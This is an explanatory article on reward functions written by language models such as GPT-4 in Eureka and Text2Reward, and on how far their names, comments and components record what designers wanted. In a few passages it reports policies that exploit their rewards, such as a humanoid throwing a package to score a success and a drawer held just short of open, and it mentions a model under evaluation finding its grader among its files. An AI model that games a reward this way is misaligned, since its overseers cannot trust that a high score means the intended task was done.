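# Reward code written by language models as a readable record of designer intent

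## What is reward code, and what could it record about a purpose?

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine so that actions leading to high numbers become more common. Reward code is a reward function written as a program that people and language models can read. Engineers have long written such programs by hand. In 2023, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues) and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues) used GPT-4 to write them from a sentence about a task, and used the programs to train simulated robots.

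A reward is a number, but the program that computes it also contains words. Its author has to name the variables, usually adds comments, and often computes the reward as a sum of labelled parts. Most of these words are about what the robot should do, so someone who reads the program may learn what its designers wanted, even when the numbers alone would not have been enough. How much a reader can learn depends on some details of how the training works.

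### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A machine's policy is the part that chooses its actions. In Eureka and Text2Reward, the policy is a small neural network. Text2Reward used networks of two or three layers with 256 units each. The network takes in measurements, such as joint angles and the position of a cube, and outputs a movement command.

Time runs in steps. At each step the policy receives its measurements and picks an action, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. A run of steps from a starting position to an end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

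$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a policy that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. By setting γ below 1, the designer has asked for speed, even though the reward function has no term for it.

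An episode also needs a termination rule, which determines when it ends. The rule may be a time limit, reaching the goal, a fall, or some combination.

The simplest reward functions give a reward only for success, which researchers call a sparse reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) defines the standard case, in which a step into a goal state receives one and every other step receives zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same scheme and ends the episode at the goal. A sparse reward defines the goal clearly but is hard to learn from, because every failed attempt receives the same total. The algorithm has no basis for preferring a near miss to an attempt in which the robot never moved. *Text2Reward* and most later work start from this problem.

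Designers therefore add terms that pay for progress, and the result is a shaped reward. The additions can go wrong. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns reward for contact with the ball may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again, and never try to win. One family of additions is provably harmless. Take any function Φ that scores how promising a state is, and pay the policy for the change in it when it moves from state s to state s′:

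$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, with discounting, the intermediate values of Φ cancel in pairs. If Φ is zero at the end, the remaining term depends only on where the episode began, so it cannot change which policy is best. The GPT-4 programs that Xie and colleagues print mostly reward being close to the object at every step instead. A shaped reward of that sort mixes what the designer wants with what the designer thought would help, and the arithmetic does not distinguish the two.

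### One reward in three forms

Take an invented case. A robot arm has to pull a drawer open by 30 centimetres. One short, successful episode of seven steps yields these rewards:

−0.22, −0.17, −0.07, −0.01, 0.17, 0.37, 10.57

This is the numeric-only form. The values rise, and something important happens at the end. With γ = 0.99, the return from the first step is almost exactly 10. Nothing in the list indicates that the task involves a robot or a drawer. A training algorithm can still use the list if it also has the measurements and actions that went with each number.

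The second form is the formula behind the numbers, with anonymous variables:

$$r = -0.5a + 2b - 0.01c + 10\,[b \ge 0.3]$$

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The formula is much more informative than the list, because a reader can use it to compute the reward for situations outside the seven steps. The reader can also see that *b* is the quantity that matters, with a threshold at 0.3, and that *a* and *c* reduce the reward. But the formula doesn't show what *b* measures, which could be the opening of a drawer, the height of a lift or the dose of a drug.

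The third form is reward code:

```python
def drawer_reward(gripper_to_handle, drawer_opening, motor_effort):
    # Get the gripper to the handle (distance in metres)
    reach = -0.5 * gripper_to_handle

    # Slide the drawer out (opening in metres)
    pull = 2.0 * drawer_opening

    # Avoid violent movements that waste energy
    effort = -0.01 * motor_effort

    # Bonus once the drawer is open far enough
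    opened = 10.0 if drawer_opening >= 0.30 else 0.0

    total = reach + pull + effort + opened
    return total, {"reach": reach, "pull": pull,
                   "effort": effort, "opened": opened}
```

The program does the same arithmetic as the formula, so both give the same seven numbers. The program also contains words and a breakdown of the reward. Its last line returns the total along with each reward component (a separately computed and named part of the total). At the fifth step, the drawer is 10 centimetres open, and the reward of 0.17 splits into 0.20 for pulling and −0.03 for effort.

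Real reward programs look much like the invented one. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write a function for opening a cabinet drawer, with weights named for distance, goal and action, and a comment above each term. Ma and colleagues instruct the model to return every component separately, as the invented program does.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, class reward code as a distinct kind of output because it is a procedure for computing a robot's progress score, whereas most methods produce only the score. They call the procedure flexible and interpretable, but only as reliable as the variables it can use. If the simulator has no variable for spilled contents, code that uses the simulator's variables cannot penalise a spill, even if the designer wants to prevent spills.

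The discount factor and the termination rule are settings of the training run and appear in none of the three forms, but they can change which policy is best. Suppose the episode ends when the drawer reaches 30 centimetres, or after 200 steps if it never does. The seven-step success is worth about 10. A policy that pulls the drawer to 29 centimetres and then holds still collects 0.58 at every remaining step, or about 47 after discounting, so the best policy leaves the drawer slightly short of open. If the episode instead always runs for 200 steps, a policy that opens the drawer collects the bonus at every step it stays open, and opening it is the best policy again. The program is identical in both cases, so someone who had only the program would guess the purpose correctly but could still get the behaviour wrong. In Text2Reward, the discount factor ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 and the episodes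 from 100 to 500 steps, depending on the benchmark and the algorithm.

### Levels of purpose

"What the designer wanted" can mean several things, and reward code is much better at holding some of them than others.

The immediate goal is the state of the world that counts as success. It is usually the easiest part of a purpose to find. One of Eureka's tasks is described as "To open the cabinet door", and it succeeds if a variable for the cabinet's position exceeds 0.39.

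Sub-goals are intermediate steps, such as reaching the handle and gripping it. The designer wants them only because they lead to the goal, so they reflect the designer's theory of how to do the task. In the anonymous formula, the sub-goal *a* looks like something the designer wants for its own sake. The name "reach" and its comment help a reader see that it is a means.

Side constraints limit how the robot may reach its goal, for example by asking it to use little energy or avoid knocking things over. In one task, a two-armed robot pushes a swivel chair and is instructed to keep it from falling. GPT-4's program subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the chair's tilt. The robot could still get a higher total reward by letting the chair fall if other terms added enough, which may or may not be what the person had in mind.

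Reward code may also record relative priorities in its weights, but these need careful interpretation. In the drawer program, the weight on pulling is four times the weight on reaching. But a gripper that starts 40 centimetres away can lose at most 0.20 per step if it only moves closer, and a drawer open to 30 centimetres gains 0.60, so the real ratio is three to one. Weights also depend on the training algorithm. For picking up a cube and moving it to a target, the human expert's program gives a reward of 1 for a successful grasp and 5 for finishing, while one of GPT-4's programs gives 0.25 and 2.25. The two programs have nearly the same structure, and Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to hyperparameter tuning (adjusting settings to make training go well), not to a disagreement about how much a grasp is worth.

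The last level is the reason someone wants the task done. A person might want the drawer open to fetch a spoon, to search for evidence, or to find out whether a new training method works. The reward could be the same in all three cases. This reason is rarely in the code, partly because it is rarely in the request. Xie and colleagues list 23 task instructions, and none gives a reason. Ma and colleagues reprint the descriptions of their 29 tasks word for word. Many of these describe the scene or the difficulty of the task. The closest to a reason is in the description of lifting a pot with two hands, which mentions that lifting is part of daily life and "a practical skill".

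The prompt in *Text2Reward* also leaves out the reason for the task. It lists what the reward for a manipulation task typically contains: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal state, a penalty on the robot's actions, and optional extra constraints on the object and the robot. This list covers sub-goals, the immediate goal and side constraints. A training algorithm would have no use for the reason behind the task.

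Reward code occasionally includes a reason for a constraint. Xie and colleagues discuss a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet without specifying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. The handle is better because pulling it is less likely to damage the furniture and the robot. One of their actual instructions, "Open a drawer by its handle", includes the constraint but not the concern about damage. In one of GPT-4's programs for turning on a faucet, a comment describes the penalty on large actions as a guard against damaging the robot. The instruction for that task does not mention damage. The comment gives a sensible reason for the penalty, but it is far from clear that the people who set the task had that reason in mind.

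### Who has access to the words

Three parties stand in quite different relations to all this text.

The language model that writes the reward code starts with the most information. It receives the task sentence and a description of the environment, and it chooses the names and comments itself. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the language model as remaining the programmer, while a reinforcement-learning loop turns its code into a policy. The language model and the policy are separate systems, which is easy to forget when people talk about "the AI" learning from its reward.

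The policy gets far less information. The program runs outside it and sends numbers to the training algorithm, which uses them to adjust the network. The network never receives the program's text, and a network that maps joint angles to movements could not interpret an English comment anyway. Training would run exactly as before if someone replaced every name in the drawer program with a meaningless placeholder and deleted the comments. The policy may still come to behave as though it had a goal, but it can learn about its designers' purpose only through the numbers and its own measurements.

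A language model that reads the code is in a third position. It may be an assistant helping an engineer check a reward before training. It may also be the system under evaluation, such as a model working on a programming task that finds the grader, the program that will score its answer, among its files. Such a model can read the names and comments as a person would, and it can use what it already knows about why people open drawers.

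Designers often implement a proxy reward, one that differs from what they want. Researchers have methods for inferring the real objective from the proxy, even without any words, so the words in reward code should be judged by what they add. How much of the designers' purpose does the code reveal beyond its numbers, and which of the writer, the policy and the reader can learn it?

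## How do Eureka and Text2Reward turn a stated goal into code?

Eureka and Text2Reward both ask GPT-4 for a reward function in Python, but they handle a poor first attempt differently. Eureka trains policies on many candidate programs and keeps the program whose policy scores best. Text2Reward trains on one program, and a person can then watch the trained robot and ask for changes. The code therefore needs different readable features in each system.

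### Eureka's search

Ma and colleagues treat reward design as a search problem. The designer has a simulator M, a learning algorithm A and a fitness function F, which scores a finished policy. The aim is to find the reward program R whose policy scores highest:

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(A_M(R))$$

Here A_M(R) is the policy produced by training on R in the simulator. The fitness function can be crude because it is mainly used to judge policies after training. For balancing a pole on a cart, it is the time the pole stays up, and for a small drone that has to hover at a point, it is the negative of the distance to that point. The reward program has the harder job of guiding a policy from random movements to a good score.

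Eureka starts a search with a prompt that contains the task sentence and part of the simulator's source code. Ma and colleagues leave out any existing reward function, and a script then extracts only the code that computes the policy's measurements. This saves money and keeps the prompt within GPT-4's length limit. The remaining code is mostly variables with names the simulator's engineers chose, such as `fingertip_pos` and `object_rot`. GPT-4 may use only these variables as inputs.

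GPT-4 independently writes 16 programs from this prompt. Some crash, but even if each had a 75% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 1% of the time. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first batch ran.

Eureka then trains a new policy on each working program with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm, and scores the results with the fitness function. It sends the best program back to GPT-4 with a report on its training and asks for an improved version. GPT-4 writes 16 more programs, and the cycle continues for five rounds. Ma and colleagues repeat the search five times for each task, so one task can use up to 400 reward programs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. They then train from scratch five times with the final program, so that its reported score does not depend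 on one lucky run.

### The report that goes back to GPT-4

The report, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, is the step that depends on the structure of the code. A script records every reward component at regular points during training and writes the values out as text, along with the fitness score and episode length. The prompt adds three tips for GPT-4: rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero; rescale, rewrite or discard a component that hardly changes; and shrink a component that is much larger than the others.

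One of the searches that Ma and colleagues print is for a humanoid that has to run as fast as possible. After the second round, the best program had two components, one for forward speed v and one for the height h of the torso:

$$r = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

The report listed ten values for each quantity. Four of them, evenly spaced through training, are enough to show the problem:

| | Start | One third | Two thirds | End |
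|---|---|---|---|---|
| `velocity_reward` | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| `posture_reward` | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Fitness score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 123.72 | 135.18 | 136.41 |

GPT-4 replied that the posture component had little effect because its values were almost constant. In the next program, it divided speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials and added a penalty for the energy of the robot's actions. A speed that had produced a reward of 204 now produces about 2.9, and a height that had produced 3.27 now produces about 1.1, so the two components are similar in size. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. It is hard to tell which edit helped, because GPT-4 made three at once and the program was also the best of a new batch of 16.

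The same search shows how feedback can remove part of the designer's purpose from the code. An earlier program contained a component called `track_reward`, which stayed at zero throughout training, so GPT-4 removed it. That was reasonable engineering, but designers sometimes care about things that training fails to improve. Eureka also keeps only the latest best program and its report in the prompt, so GPT-4 no longer sees older versions. Someone who reads the final program cannot tell that an earlier one tried to reward tracking.

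Ma and colleagues measured how much the component values matter by removing them. In this variant, the report contained only the fitness score. They compared the two versions on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, using a normalised score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

A score of 0 means the reward program did no better than training on the fitness function directly, and 1 means it did as well as the human expert's reward. Without the component values, the average score fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger for robots with more measurements. So seeing the reward broken down by component clearly helped GPT-4 revise it. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the component names helped, because it removed the values together with their labels, and GPT-4 could still read all the names in its own program in both versions.

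### Which readable features Eureka demands

Eureka's prompts require two features that make the code easier to read. The function must return its components in a dictionary (a list of labelled values), as the drawer program does. If it transforms a component, for example with an exponential, it must also define a "temperature", a named variable inside the function that controls how sharply the component responds. The 5 and the 10 in the humanoid program are temperatures.

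Both requirements help the search. The script needs the dictionary to track the components, and one of the tips suggests changing a component's temperature if it isn't improving. The names don't have to mean anything, since a program with components called `c1` and `c2` would satisfy the prompt and the script would track it just as well. GPT-4 wrote descriptive names like `distance_penalty` and `drawer_opening_reward` without being instructed to.

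The prompts do not mention comments, but GPT-4 usually writes them. Many describe the next line, for example by labeling the forward-speed calculation as such. A few give a purpose. Others record changes made during the search. In the humanoid program, GPT-4 wrote beside the speed temperature that it had raised the value from 1 to 5 to balance the components. These comments explain the tuning but reveal very little about what the designers wanted.

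GPT-4 also writes prose around the code. For the humanoid, it writes that the posture component is meant to encourage an upright posture and that the energy penalty should reduce the robot's energy use. These explanations are often clearer than the comments, but they are outside the program, so anyone who saves only the function loses them.

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues started Eureka from rewards written by human experts and found them often harder to interpret than Eureka's own. They had to remove surplus variables and add the dictionary of reward components before the search could begin. On a task that involved pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, policies trained on the human reward succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 91% for policies trained on Eureka's revision.

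### How well Eureka's programs work

Eureka reports that its rewards beat the expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, which makes 24 of 29.

The result is still strong, because the experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and Ma and colleagues kept training settings that suited the experts' rewards. GPT-4 probably hadn't memorised the answers, because both sets of tasks came out around or after the end of its training data. Eureka's reward also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then to follow a sequence of positions.

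But Eureka chose its programs with the same fitness function that later graded them, so the result shows that the search is good at raising a given score. If that score omits something people care about, 400 attempts to raise the score will not add the missing part. For tasks without a good score, Ma and colleagues let a person write the feedback in place of the automatic report.

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with L2R, an earlier system in which a language model fills in a template and then calls reward functions that people have written in advance. L2R's program for the humanoid is about as readable as reward code can be, with three lines that set targets for the torso's height, speed and direction. Its normalised score was 0.0, so it did no better than the fitness function alone. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the template, which limits what a program can express. Eureka's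 longer programs take more effort to read, but some of the extra length is useful.

### Text2Reward's description, example and repairs

Text2Reward gives GPT-4 a short description of the environment, written by an expert as a set of Python classes, instead of the simulator's source code. In the description for a robot arm, the robot has a gripper position, two fingers and a function called `check_grasp`, and a cube has a position and a velocity. Most lines end in a comment that explains the variable. Xie and colleagues chose this format because it is compact and language models are trained on a great deal of Python. The description is already an interpretation of the environment, written by someone who knows which facts tend to matter for a reward.

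The prompt then adds background, such as functions for handling rotations and a tip that rewarding a task in stages can make training more stable. The instruction comes next. Some instructions include an exact test of success. For example, the one for turning on a faucet ends by defining the task as finished when the handle's joint has turned past a target position.

In Text2Reward, GPT-4 must explain what the task means before it writes the reward function. The prompt allows comments "as your thoughts" and requires the function to return a single number. Eureka's prompt requires a dictionary of separate reward components and has no instruction about comments. Text2Reward doesn't need such a dictionary because no script analyses the components. GPT-4 often names the parts of the reward anyway, but it adds them together before the function returns.

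Text2Reward can also include a worked example, drawn from a library of instructions paired with working reward programs. A separate model converts each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Text2Reward retrieves the program whose instruction is closest to the new one. Xie and colleagues use one example at a time and exclude the expert's program for the task itself so that GPT-4 cannot copy it. They call this setting few-shot and the version without an example zero-shot.

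GPT-4's zero-shot reward programs for cube tasks mostly add up weighted terms. When the prompt includes an example, GPT-4 tends to write staged programs, in which the reward for lifting a cube begins only once the robot has grasped it. Xie and colleagues find that staged programs usually lead to better training. They are also more informative to read, because their conditions show which steps depend on which.

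GPT-4 seems to copy more from the example than its structure, however. Xie and colleagues print the expert's program and GPT-4's few-shot program for two similar tasks, lifting a cube and moving a cube to a target. The rewards for a grasp and for success are as follows:

| | Expert: grasp | Expert: success | GPT-4: grasp | GPT-4: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 5 |
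| Moving a cube to a target | 1 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The numbers have swapped places, and so have some variable names. For example, `tcp_to_obj_dist` appears in the expert's program for moving a cube and in GPT-4's program for lifting one. GPT-4 may have seen each expert program as the example for the other task and copied its numbers, which is a simpler explanation than the tuning that Xie and colleagues suggest. If so, the 2.25 in GPT-4's program records a choice somebody made for a different task, not a judgement about moving cubes.

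Once GPT-4 has written a function, Text2Reward runs it. If the code crashes, Text2Reward sends the error message back to GPT-4, which revises the code until it runs. Xie and colleagues report that this step cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. It catches misspelt variables and arrays of the wrong size, but it doesn't catch a function that rewards the wrong thing, because such a function can run without crashing.

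Text2Reward then trains the robot with PPO or a similar algorithm, SAC (soft actor-critic). A user can watch videos of the trained robot and describe what is wrong in ordinary language, without seeing the code. In a test on stacking two cubes, two rounds of comments raised the success rate of the few-shot programs from zero to almost 100%. Comments helped less when the first program was poor, as the zero-shot ones tended to be.

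Even without human comments, Text2Reward matched or beat expert reward code in final success rate and learning speed on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. It also taught two simulated robots six movements for which no expert reward existed, including a back flip. Researchers watched 100 attempts at each movement and counted 94 to 100 successes. Policies for picking up and stacking cubes also worked on a real robot arm.

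Opening a door was one of the tasks on which GPT-4's few-shot program outperformed an expert's. The program omitted the expert's last stage, in which the robot steadies the door. Xie and colleagues explain that this made the task easier to learn, and that the robot finished it in a slightly different way. The program was therefore a less complete record of what the expert had wanted from the robot, even though it did better on the measure they used.

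### How later systems changed the recipe

Systems from 2025 and 2026 keep the basic loop of writing a reward, training on it and revising it, but they change what feedback the model gets and which parts of the program it revises. Three examples from 2026 affect readability in different ways. None of their evaluations tests whether people can understand the code, so any comparison of readability has to be based on what the systems require of the code and on the programs they produce.

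*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of the fitness function. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka produced a policy that threw the package to the target instead. The policy counted as a success because the package arrived, and none of the numbers in Eureka's report showed a problem.

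Their system uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into roughly five to ten subtasks and write a reward with components for each one. After training, GPT-5 scores each subtask from images of the robot's attempts, then revises both the list of subtasks and the code. In one round, it detected that the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso, and it revised the code to reward forward movement only while both hands are touching the package.

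Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos of each policy followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. On four humanoid tasks, their system averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks more often (52% against 42%). The new system's ratings may be somewhat inflated, because it selects its programs using a language model's assessment of the robot's behaviour and a related model then grades the outcome. But throwing a package plainly does not follow the instruction, and a success rate cannot show that.

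The system's code is more heavily labelled than Eureka's. The prompt requires an explicit weight for each component and a name that starts with `reward_`. GPT-5 also adds unprompted comments that tie sections of the code to numbered subtasks. A reader can therefore trace most lines back to a phrase in the instruction. This labelling makes the code longer, and the first reward for the package task has 12 components and more than a hundred lines.

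Most of the improvement in behaviour came from image feedback and from reusing the previous round's best policy, not from the labels. Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and on a task in which a robot plugs in a charger. Image feedback and policy reuse together raised the average rating from 0.31 to 0.82. Adding the subtasks raised it only to 0.84, though it also increased the success rate from 83% to 100%.

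Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLREF* that Eureka can lose a good reward component whenever GPT-4 rewrites the whole function. MLREF instead searches over individual components, called modules, and keeps them in a permanent pool. The language model names each module, lists its inputs and describes in plain language what it is meant to do before writing its code. In later rounds, the model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, but it must give a reason each time. If a round goes badly, the system returns to the previous pool.

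Across 17 tasks, MLREF beat Eureka and another recent system by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. It also asks for more description of purpose than the other systems do. Module names affect the search because, when several versions of the pool contain modules with the same name, MLREF keeps the version that performed best. The "modify" operation changes a module's code but not its description, so the descriptions can become outdated.

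MLREF's weights are harder to interpret because they combine the language model's assessment of each module with a statistical measure of whether the module's reward rose and fell with performance during training. If a module penalises falling and the robot almost never falls, the module's value will barely change, so the statistical measure will add little to its weight, however much the designers care about falls. The language model's assessment may make up for this, but the combined weight no longer represents anyone's estimate of the module's importance.

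*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) extends the search beyond reward code. In its system, LIMEN, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also writes a program that determines what the policy can observe. On a grid-world task of placing one object next to another, policies succeeded 99% of the time when LIMEN evolved both programs and 19% when it evolved only the reward. The reward-only search had produced a sensible program with bonuses for each stage, but the policy's standard observations did not describe how the objects were related. On a robot-arm task, evolving only the reward worked better, with 70% success compared with 45% for both.

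LIMEN doesn't specifically require rewards to be readable. It tests 30 pairs of programs in each search and keeps a varied archive of them, sorted by the number of values the policy observes and by the complexity of the reward code. It measures complexity by counting syntax elements. Adding comments or renaming variables doesn't change the count, so two programs with the same arithmetic and very different wording would occupy the same place in the archive. The wording can still influence the search, because Claude reads earlier programs before writing a new one.

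## Whose purposes end up in the code, and what did the model that wrote it know?

The instruction for Eureka's cabinet task mentions a door, but the program GPT-4 wrote for it uses the word "drawer" instead. GPT-4 took the word from the simulator's engineers, who had named one of the environment's variables `drawer_grasp_pos`. The program takes that variable as an input, and GPT-4 reused "drawer" in names of its own, such as `drawer_opening` and `drawer_opening_reward`. Someone who read the program would correctly conclude that the robot opens a drawer, but that information came from an engineer labelling part of a cabinet, not from whoever set the task.

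Many words in reward code have a history like this, so it helps to know who chose a word before treating it as evidence of what the designers wanted.

### Who chose the words

The goal usually comes from the task sentence. Ma and colleagues took theirs from the official descriptions in the benchmarks' code where they could, so benchmark designers had written them as notes for other researchers. Some of these notes are unreliable. In four of the tasks, a pair of robot hands opens or closes a door, and the description contradicts the task's name. The two tasks with "Close" in their names are described as opening a closed door, and the two with "Open" as closing an open one. Each description begins with the task's name, so GPT-4 received both of the conflicting goals.

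The fitness function determines which of GPT-4's readings of a task survive, although it adds no text to the reward program. It tests a variable called `door_handle_dist`, presumably the distance between the handles of a double door. If so, the success criterion matches the task's name and contradicts its description in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, DoorOpenOutward, it matches the description and contradicts the name. Eureka selects programs by this score, so on the first three tasks a program that followed the description would lose to one that moved the door the opposite way.

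Engineers can also reveal the goal through the names they choose. In the task of turning an object in a simulated hand, somebody had already decided which orientation was the goal and named the variable that stores it `goal_rot`. GPT-4's first program for the task has a single term, which compares `object_rot` with `goal_rot`. A programmer could probably have written that term without reading the task sentence.

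Descriptive variable names are not essential, though. In MuJoCo, a different simulator, GPT-4 had to pick measurements out of an array of 376 numbers, and a long comment documented what they were. The humanoid trained with its reward was still faster than the one trained with the official reward, scoring 7.68 against 5.92.

Some reward terms that look like GPT-4's own ideas come from the prompt. In a Text2Reward program for lifting a cube, GPT-4 explains one penalty with the comment "We don't want robot to take very big action". The task instruction covers only picking up the cube and lifting it by 0.2 metres, but Xie and colleagues' prompt includes a penalty on the robot's actions in its list of typical reward parts, and GPT-4 followed the list. The comment is closer to a paraphrase of a template that covers every task in the benchmark than to a design team's view about this robot.

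Other terms seem to come only from GPT-4's general knowledge. In the task where a hand turns an object, GPT-4 responded to the first training report by adding a penalty on fast rotation. Its stated reason was to make the spinning more stable, which nobody had asked for. The penalty stayed because the new program scored 10.43 successes in a row, up from 9.29. If every program with the penalty had scored badly, Eureka would have discarded the penalty, even if someone wanted the hand to turn objects gently.

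### What GPT-4 worked out for itself

For each of these tasks, GPT-4 was given the goal in a sentence, and sometimes again in a variable name, and wrote it into the program. A term called `drawer_opening_reward` in the output is therefore evidence that GPT-4 read its prompt. We can learn more from the program about how GPT-4 interpreted the sentence and which intermediate steps it expected to help.

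These choices were often quite different from a human expert's. Ma and colleagues took the steps from training runs with Eureka's rewards, scored each step with both Eureka's reward and the expert's, and measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. On the cabinet task, one of GPT-4's programs had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's reward and a normalised score of 11.98, where the expert's reward scores 1. The two rewards were written for the same goal but tended to give high scores to different moments of an episode.

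GPT-4's cabinet program also shows that the presence of a term reveals little about its importance. One term rewards bringing the gripper to the handle, another rewards closing the fingers around it, and a third rewards opening the drawer. The first two can never exceed 1, while the third grows exponentially and reaches about 2,400 at the success threshold of 0.39. A reader who looked only at the names would think the three sub-goals mattered about equally.

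When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from human-written rewards, it did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone on every task they tried, even when the human reward was poor. They infer that people are generally good at knowing which variables matter but worse at building a reward from them, a step GPT-4 can help with. If they are right, the choice of variables in a human-written reward is better evidence of its author's purpose than the formulas are.

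GPT-4 probably understands a good deal about people's purposes, since it can fill in what a short sentence leaves out. But one of Ma and colleagues' experiments shows that it doesn't always use that understanding unprompted.

### Teaching a humanoid to run

The task was to make a simulated humanoid "run as fast as possible". A person watched the trained robot and typed comments in place of Eureka's automatic report, and GPT-4 wrote one program per round instead of 16.

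GPT-4's first program rewards forward speed and penalises energy use, joints at the limit of their range, and falling. The robot learned to move forward in squat jumps. Eureka's usual fitness function for this task measures only forward progress, so it would not have penalised the jumps. The person giving feedback objected to them and asked for something that resembled running.

GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a reward for an upright torso. The robot now alternated its legs but stayed very low, in what the person called a duck walk. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, penalised a low torso and added a reward for height. The robot then hopped forward on one foot. In the fourth program, GPT-4 penalised unequal use of the legs and fast rotation, but it also dropped the low-torso penalty and the height reward. The person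 noticed the missing penalty and asked for it back. GPT-4 apologised and restored it, but did not restore the height reward, which the person hadn't mentioned.

The final program therefore contains terms from several sources:

| Term in the final program | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | The task sentence |
| Energy use, joint limits, falling | GPT-4's general knowledge or the simulator's parameter names |
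| Alternating legs, feet on the ground, upright torso | GPT-4's answer to the complaint about squat jumps |
| Torso not too low | GPT-4's answer to the complaint about the duck walk, restored on request |
| Equal use of the legs, no fast rotation | GPT-4's answer to the complaint about hopping |

The second row is uncertain because of the program's inputs. The 16 inputs include `energy_cost_scale`, `joints_at_limit_cost_scale` and `death_cost`. None of the three appears in the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for the humanoid, and they look like settings for an existing reward function. GPT-4 may have been given that function's inputs in this experiment or reproduced them from its training data. Either way, the names could have suggested all three penalties. But GPT-4 also added an energy penalty in the automatic search for the same task, where its program had no such input,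 so it may add one by default.

GPT-4 leaves half of the 16 inputs unused. One of these is `heading_weight`, whose name suggests that an earlier designer cared which way the robot was facing.

GPT-4 surely had some idea from the start that people don't run in squat jumps, because it wrote terms about legs and posture as soon as someone complained. The first program is therefore a poor guide to what GPT-4 knew about running. The final program is mainly a record of complaints. It doesn't contain the word "run", and one of its terms fits walking better than running, because a runner has both feet off the ground at some point in every stride.

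Some of the purpose also stayed in the conversation. When GPT-4 restored the low-torso penalty, it told the person that the penalty was meant to discourage the duck walk, but the comment in the program is only "Penalize for low torso position". An earlier version of the program had the same comment, and GPT-4 still dropped the penalty one round later. The person had it restored, and must have read the code to do so.

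Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order. One showed this humanoid, and the other a humanoid trained with the best reward from Eureka's automatic search. The students had varying familiarity with reinforcement learning and no part in the research. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, even though it ran a bit slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

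The study compared only one pair of policies, so it provides little evidence about how often human comments would help. It does show that the instruction was incomplete, because it specified speed and most viewers preferred the slower robot. The result may not reveal the designers' purpose, since the students hadn't set the task and a team that wanted a speed record could reasonably have preferred the faster robot.

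### Instructions that leave something out

In Text2Reward's examples of human feedback, the researchers themselves played the part of the user.

One instruction was "Control the Ant to lie down", where the ant is a four-legged robot. The instruction doesn't specify which way up the ant should be. The user disliked the result and said the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". Taken literally, those are the same position, but GPT-4 wrote a new program and the next policy satisfied the user. The correction supplied a part of the user's purpose that GPT-4 had no way to know. Such a gap need not show up as a failure, since the ant lay down successfully in 98 of 100 attempts even without a correction.

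A correction can also repeat a requirement that GPT-4 had already been given. The instruction for stacking two cubes requires the robot to let go of the upper cube at the end, and GPT-4's first program includes this in its test for success. The robot stacked the cube but held on to it. The user wrote that it should release the cube, and GPT-4 added a reward of 3 for letting go and a penalty of 3 for holding on. In the next round the user asked for a denser reward, meaning more feedback along the way, and GPT-4 added more terms about gripping and releasing. The designer's purpose was the same throughout, but the final program has far more about releasing the cube than the first one because it was hard to train the robot to let go.

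The door-opening program that left out the expert's last stage is a different case, because that stage appeared only in the expert's code, which GPT-4 never saw. The instruction defines the task as finished when the cabinet door has turned past a target position. In the expert's program, passing that position starts this last stage, which encourages a steady door by penalising any remaining movement and adding a bonus once the door is nearly still. GPT-4's program followed the instruction, so someone who read the program would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

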